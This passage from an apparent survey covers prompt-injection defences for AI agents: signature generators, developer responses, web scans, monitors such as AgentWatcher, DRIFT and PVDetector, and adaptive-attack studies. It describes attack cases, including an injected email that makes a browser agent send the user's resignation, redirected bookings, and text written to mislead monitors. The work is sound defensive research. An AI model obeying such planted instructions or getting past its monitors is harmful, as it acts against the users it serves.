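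| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless samples flagged | Rules produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95.4% | 0% | 27 |
| No rewriting of existing rules | 94.4% | 1.4% | 73 |
| No saved samples | 86.6% | 0.9% | 47 |
| No trial runs in Suricata | 72.2% | 0.1% | 43 |

Without trial runs, 14 percent of the rules did not follow Suricata's format. When GRIDAI ran without rewriting, it produced a separate rule for almost every training attack, and the larger collection flagged more harmless traffic while detecting about the same number of attacks.

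The test produced no false alarms on 18,000 samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.017 percent, or 170 false alarms per million inputs. The test attacks were also fairly easy to describe with signatures. Li, Duan and colleagues selected them by running existing hand-written rules on the recorded traffic, so a text pattern could catch every one.

Prompt injections often lack such a pattern. A similar system could check that a rule matches the injections it has seen, but the rule could still miss the next paraphrase. The study also didn't include attackers trying to mislead the rule writer. If an attacker planted the same red herring in the saved sample and the new variant, a rule that required it would still pass GRIDAI's check.

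### How AI developers respond

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described how they use newly found injections to improve their defences. None of these accounts gives a response time.

OpenAI relies heavily on finding attacks before criminals do. In December 2025, it described an attacking model that tests attacks on a simulated copy of the browser agent and can read the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one test, the attacking model planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After the attacking model found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent to resist them and released the new version to all users of its Atlas browser. OpenAI says it can also imitate attacks seen in real use and train the agent against those.

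Google combines classifier retraining with rules it can deploy quickly. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks from the company's own testers, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and check for duplicates. A program then generates variants, some for retraining classifiers and others for testing them. For urgent threats, staff can add "regex takedowns", text patterns deployed through a configuration change, while the slower retraining continues. Google, like Cisco, therefore uses signatures as a stopgap. It presents fully automatic retraining as future work.

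Anthropic measured the effect of its updates in November 2025 by testing its browser extension against an attacker that combined techniques known to work and could make 100 attempts in each scenario. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0 percent with no additional safeguards, 7.6 percent with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The improved safeguards helped older models almost as much. They held the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent, well below the 7.6 percent for the newer Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards. Better detection and better handling of detected attacks therefore mattered more in this test than a better model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan,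 attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts.

Microsoft's email filter now blocks messages that contain prompt injections. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter treats them as high-confidence phishing and keeps them out of the user's mailbox. Otherwise, Microsoft's search index could store their hidden text and pass it to Copilot when the user later asked a question. Microsoft doesn't rely on the filter alone. Its guidance on indirect injection is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to design systems that can contain them.

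### Injections on the open web

Two scans of the public web give a rough idea of what these defences face. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to separate instructions aimed at AI systems from text that only discussed or quoted them.

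They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. If attacks were that rare in the earlier example, only about one alert in 125 would be real. But an agent doesn't visit pages at random, so it may meet injections more or less often than that.

The phrase search wrongly flagged only about one harmless page in 110,000 (roughly 0.0009 percent), less than a hundredth of the false-positive rate in the earlier example. Even so, more than half of the pages it flagged were harmless, including tutorials, code examples and news articles.

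Most of the injections were not attempts at crime. Website operators had placed about 80 percent of them on their own sites, often to stop AI systems from copying content or to reveal automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. Google found a similar mixture in a scan published in April 2026: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to turn AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and several looked like experiments.

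Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, including some from two additional sources, and 54 wording templates accounted for 95 percent of them. One template appeared on more than 1,000 sites. A few dozen hand-written signatures could therefore catch nearly all of these injections.

That result partly reflects how the researchers searched. Both scans began with known phrases, so they would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording. The common injections also rarely succeeded. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, their highest success rate was 8 percent, against smaller models reading plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Signatures for the common templates would therefore mostly stop attacks that were likely to fail anyway.

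An injection's location on a page may be more useful evidence than its wording. About 70 percent of the injections were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, comments and metadata, whereas an article that quotes an attack normally displays it. SYARA's example rule checks only for text hidden by a style setting, so even a corrected version would miss injections in those places.

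Google repeated its scan on several versions of the web archive and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, and the increase doesn't show how quickly attackers changed their wording. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that attackers began using injections against Copilot soon after Copilot's launch.

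## 2025 to 2026: model-written rules and limits on what agents may do

Signatures can cover a few dozen known templates, but a reworded injection gets past them. Some researchers have therefore replaced rules about wording with rules about what a passage asks an agent to do, which actions the user's task requires, or which requests fall outside the agent's job. No text pattern can express a condition like "asks for something beyond the task", so their systems use language models to apply the rules.

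### Rules about what a passage asks for

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions in two steps. The first step reduces the amount of text to check, because an agent may have read many web pages and emails before it acts, and existing detectors get worse as the text gets longer.

When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, a number that roughly reflects how much it draws on that token. AgentWatcher gives a model the user's task, the outside text and the agent's action, then calculates the average weight *A*(*j*) that the action's tokens give to each token *j* of the outside text. It slides a window of ten tokens along that text and scores each position:

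$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}A(i+k)$$

AgentWatcher keeps the highest-scoring window, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, or 630 tokens in total. The extra tokens make it less likely that a passage will contain only part of an injection.

Wang, Zou and colleagues treat these passages as the cause of the action, but attention is only a rough sign of influence. In most of their tests, the attention weights also came from a different model than the one that acted. The first step made little difference on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, where attacks succeeded no more often when the monitor read everything. It helped more with long pieces of code, where it cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 10 to 3 percent.

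In the second step, a small language model receives the passages, a summary of the user's task, the agent's action and a list of written rules. It gives a short explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out any injection it finds. The ten standard rules cover cases such as requests for extra work, links to outside websites and text that poses as a system message. For agents that use tools, three more rules describe harmless cases. One exempts text from a source the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as an injection.

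The researchers wrote these rules by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini write ten rules in each of three ways:

- without any examples;
- by summarising 100 random samples from the monitor's training data;
- as five rules about what is an injection and five about what isn't.

| Rules | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | Standard attacks that succeeded | Stronger attacks that succeeded | Attacks on long texts that succeeded |
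|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 73% | 22% | 22% | 48% |
| Written by people | 71% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Written without examples | 69% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Summarised from samples | 65% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Five of each kind | 71% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The last column averages twelve results from two kinds of attack on six collections of documents and code. For comparison, five other detectors let 5 to 15 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeed.

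Wang, Zou and colleagues call the generated rules comparable to the human-written ones, which is fair given these figures. But the AgentDojo tests used only 200 randomly chosen cases, so 1 percent means about two successful attacks, and zero successes in 200 is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent. The task completion rate was also six points lower with the rules summarised from samples. That drop could be chance in a sample this small, or a side effect of listing only attacks, since the set that included harmless cases showed no drop.

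The study has no test without the rules, so it is unclear how much they matter. The monitor had trained on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections, but even without that training, only 2 percent of the standard attacks succeeded. Its instructions also told it to look for prompt injections and included a worked example. A model that already knows what a prompt injection is might do about as well with any sensible list of rules, which would explain why rules written without examples did as well as the others. The experiment shows that a model can write a usable list, but not that it can learn something new from an attack it has just seen.

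The test attacks partly resembled the samples used to write the rules. GPT-4o-mini wrote the injections in the samples and GPT-5 wrote those in the long texts, and both tailored short instructions to the surrounding text. Both sets included code. Their aims differed somewhat, as many of the samples involved theft or sabotage, while the injections in the long texts tried to insert advertising or phishing links, or to make the model refuse the task or report a fault. AgentDojo's attacks came from a separate source but use a stock wording published in 2024. Unlike Anthropic's evaluation with jailbreak prompts, none of these evaluations trained on earlier attacks and tested on later ones.

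Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Checking every action in a 50-step task would add nearly seven minutes, so the researchers suggest checking only risky actions, such as running commands or using passwords.

### Permissions drawn from the user's request

A defence can also start from what the user asked for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, use language models to work out which actions a task requires and to handle departures from that plan:

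1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a planner turns the user's request into the shortest sequence of tool calls that should fulfil it, with a checklist of the values each call should contain.
2. A validator compares each call the agent proposes with the plan. It approves an unplanned call that only reads data. If the call would change data or affect someone else, the validator judges whether it fits the user's request. If it doesn't, the agent has to ask the user.
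3. An isolator looks for instructions in each tool's output that conflict with the user's request. A separate program removes them before the text enters the agent's memory.

Suppose a user asks for a flight from Paris to London and an attacker injects an instruction to book one from London to New York instead. Both bookings use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools would allow either. The checklist specifies the cities, so the validator can catch the change.

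Li, Liu and colleagues tested each part on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner only | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

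A fixed plan stopped most attacks but also stopped a third of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. The loss was largest for tasks with three or more steps, because the agent often has to read something before it can tell what to do next. Allowing exceptions recovered most of the lost tasks but let some attacks through again. The isolator then stopped most of those attacks.

In the tests, every request for the user's approval counted as a refusal. A real user could approve legitimate actions, allowing the agent to complete more tasks, but could also approve an attack.

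DRIFT used 2.37 million tokens on the benchmark, nearly three times as many as the undefended agent. CaMeL, an earlier system with fixed policies, used 6.09 million. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but when there were no attacks, its task completion rate was about 19 percentage points lower than DRIFT's.

Results were much worse on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of open-ended shopping, software and everyday tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues report that all the defences they tested did poorly and that CaMeL completed no tasks. Planning in advance helps little when the agent has to find its instructions in an email or on a web page.

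AgentWatcher did better on AgentDyn, where no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 48.3 percent of tasks. But its designers added a rule about other people's bank details and contact information that they used only for this benchmark, so the result may partly reflect adjustment to the test.

One of AgentWatcher's errors on AgentDyn shows why such tasks are difficult. A user had asked the agent to buy a pencil set. The user's inbox contained an email from someone named Alice, who wanted a light bulb and had included login details so the user could pay from Alice's account. The monitor flagged the email as an injection. The email asked for an unrelated purchase with someone else's password, but the request was harmless. Wang, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could reliably classify such an email without knowing whether to trust its sender.

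### Requests outside the agent's job

PVDetector needs neither a plan nor written rules. It checks a model's internal activations for signs that a request falls outside the agent's job. It is also much faster than AgentWatcher, because the model computes the activations anyway. Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured PVDetector at 0.11 seconds per query.

The detector wrongly flagged between 0.3 and 2.7 percent of harmless questions to a recipe agent, depending on the model behind it. For a factory agent that could read data but not change it, the rate was 3.7 percent. If attacks were as rare as in the earlier example of a million inputs, nearly all alerts would be false. The rates might be higher in practice. A language model wrote the harmless questions, and the researchers kept only those the agent agreed to answer, which probably removed some borderline cases.

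PVDetector's low miss rates come from tests in which users sent attacks directly to the agent. The tests did not include injections hidden in web pages or emails, so they don't show whether the same signal would appear when an agent reads a planted instruction while working on a permitted task.

The signal also depends partly on the agent. When the researchers built the detector for a trip-planning agent and used it on the recipe agent, it missed 26.7 percent of one kind of attack on a Llama model but less than 3 percent of the other kinds. A developer can avoid most of this problem by preparing about 30 pairs of questions for each agent, which is far less work than collecting attacks.

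### Why these rules need fewer attacks

DRIFT and PVDetector need no attack samples because they start from what the agent is supposed to do. Brumley and colleagues also based their worm signatures on the software flaw instead of the attack's wording, but still needed one working exploit. AgentWatcher's monitor was trained on thousands of artificial injections, but it did nearly as well without that training, and a model could write the monitor's rules without seeing any attacks.

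One of the main weaknesses of the worm signature generators was that attackers could feed them misleading samples. An attacker who controls a web page can't do this to DRIFT's planner, which reads only the user's request. AgentWatcher's rules would be more exposed if a defender derived them from attacks seen in real use, because attackers could then write some of the samples.

Basing limits on the user's task works best when the attacker wants an action that the task doesn't require. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the latest sales figures. DRIFT's plan would include reading emails but not sending them, so the validator should reject the attempt. AgentWatcher has a rule against requests for extra work.

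Other injections change how the agent performs an action the user did request. Wang, Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave an email's recipient unchanged and add a phishing advertisement to its text. A policy about who may receive which data would not stop this. A planner could include the recipient in a checklist, but it can't specify the full text of an email the agent hasn't written yet.

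OpenAI's apartment example is harder still because the agent is supposed to search the listings and recommend one, so an injection can change the recommendation without an unplanned tool call. Li, Liu and colleagues give a similar example with a hotel, and they added the isolator partly for such cases. PVDetector would probably miss the apartment injection, because recommending apartments is the agent's job. AgentWatcher might miss it too if the user had named the listings site, since its rules exempt text from named sources. These are inferences from the designs, as none of the three studies tested this example.

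DRIFT automatically approves read-only actions, which may leave another gap. Opening a web page can send information to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain data. Whether DRIFT would catch this depends on how it classifies the tool that opens pages.

### Attackers who can try again

Most of the success rates above come from fixed sets of attacks. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from several AI laboratories and universities adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90 percent against most.

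*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. In its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another that is doing a job such as answering support tickets or deciding whether to accept a paper. After each failure, the attacking model receives the defending model's reply and can revise its attack, for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

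In the first round, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and 1.0 percent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, attackers had succeeded in 7.9 percent of contests against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the tests ended.

Some of this increase could come from having more attempts. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success would work at least once in 15 independent attempts 14 percent of the time. But Jain and colleagues also tested, on three scenarios, attackers that could not see their earlier attempts. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while those with a record of past attempts won 13 of 36. Both groups had 15 rounds, so learning from failed attempts seems to matter more than just making more of them.

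The attacker needs to see how the target responds, which is easier with a public chatbot than with a stranger's email agent. In another test, giving the defending model a memory of earlier attempts cut the attackers' success rate from 57 to 31 percent.

A fixed test set resembles the first round of these contests, so a low attack success rate on one can greatly understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. The attacks in the set may also have been written for other models. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attacks and found that they worked again 67 percent of the time against the same model, but only 12 percent against the other two. A new model can therefore do well on an old test set without being much harder to attack. Likewise, a signature made from an attack on one model may do little to protect another.

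They also tested a one-paragraph rule instructing the defending model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, attackers' success rate fell from 41 to 26 percent. In two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, the kind of attack the rule described, attackers went from winning 23 of 90 contests to winning none. In a scenario where the attacker tried to extract a password, which the rule did not describe, they won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the rule.

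These contests are limited evidence about working agents because the defending models had no real tools. There were also only five contests for each scenario and pair of models, so the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance.

The AgentWatcher, DRIFT and PVDetector papers each include tests against some adaptive attacks. In AgentWatcher's code-completion test, text aimed at the monitor raised the attack success rate from 2 or 3 percent to as much as 9 percent, and automated searches for better attacks reached 6 and 8 percent. The attack success rate against DRIFT rose from 1.4 to about 2 percent. PVDetector caught every attack in a test based on 50 requests, even though the attacker knew how it worked.

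These results are encouraging, but each covers a narrow range of attackers. AgentWatcher's test used only one dataset, and DRIFT's designers developed their automated attacks on a few cases. Wang, Zou and colleagues caution that strong adaptive attacks remain very hard to defend against.

### Success rates in system cards

Developers now publish some prompt injection test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The results for a single model can vary widely with the test. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1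 percent with them.

Four months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), its card gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk this implies depends on whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41 percent of individual attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The model is far safer if attackers succeed in only 0.41 percent of scenarios even after 200 attempts.

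The improvement in coding did not extend equally to other areas. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, as roughly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 to attacks on agents. But Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate up to that time on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

Opus 5 followed in July. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet". Its clean record in the browser tests fits that claim. But Gray Swan's broader test allowed only 15 attempts, so its result can't be compared directly with the Opus 4.6 results after 200 attempts.

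Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model's system card again covers prompt injection in agents. Attack success rates for earlier models are a poor guide to the new one, since an attack that fails on one model may work on the next.
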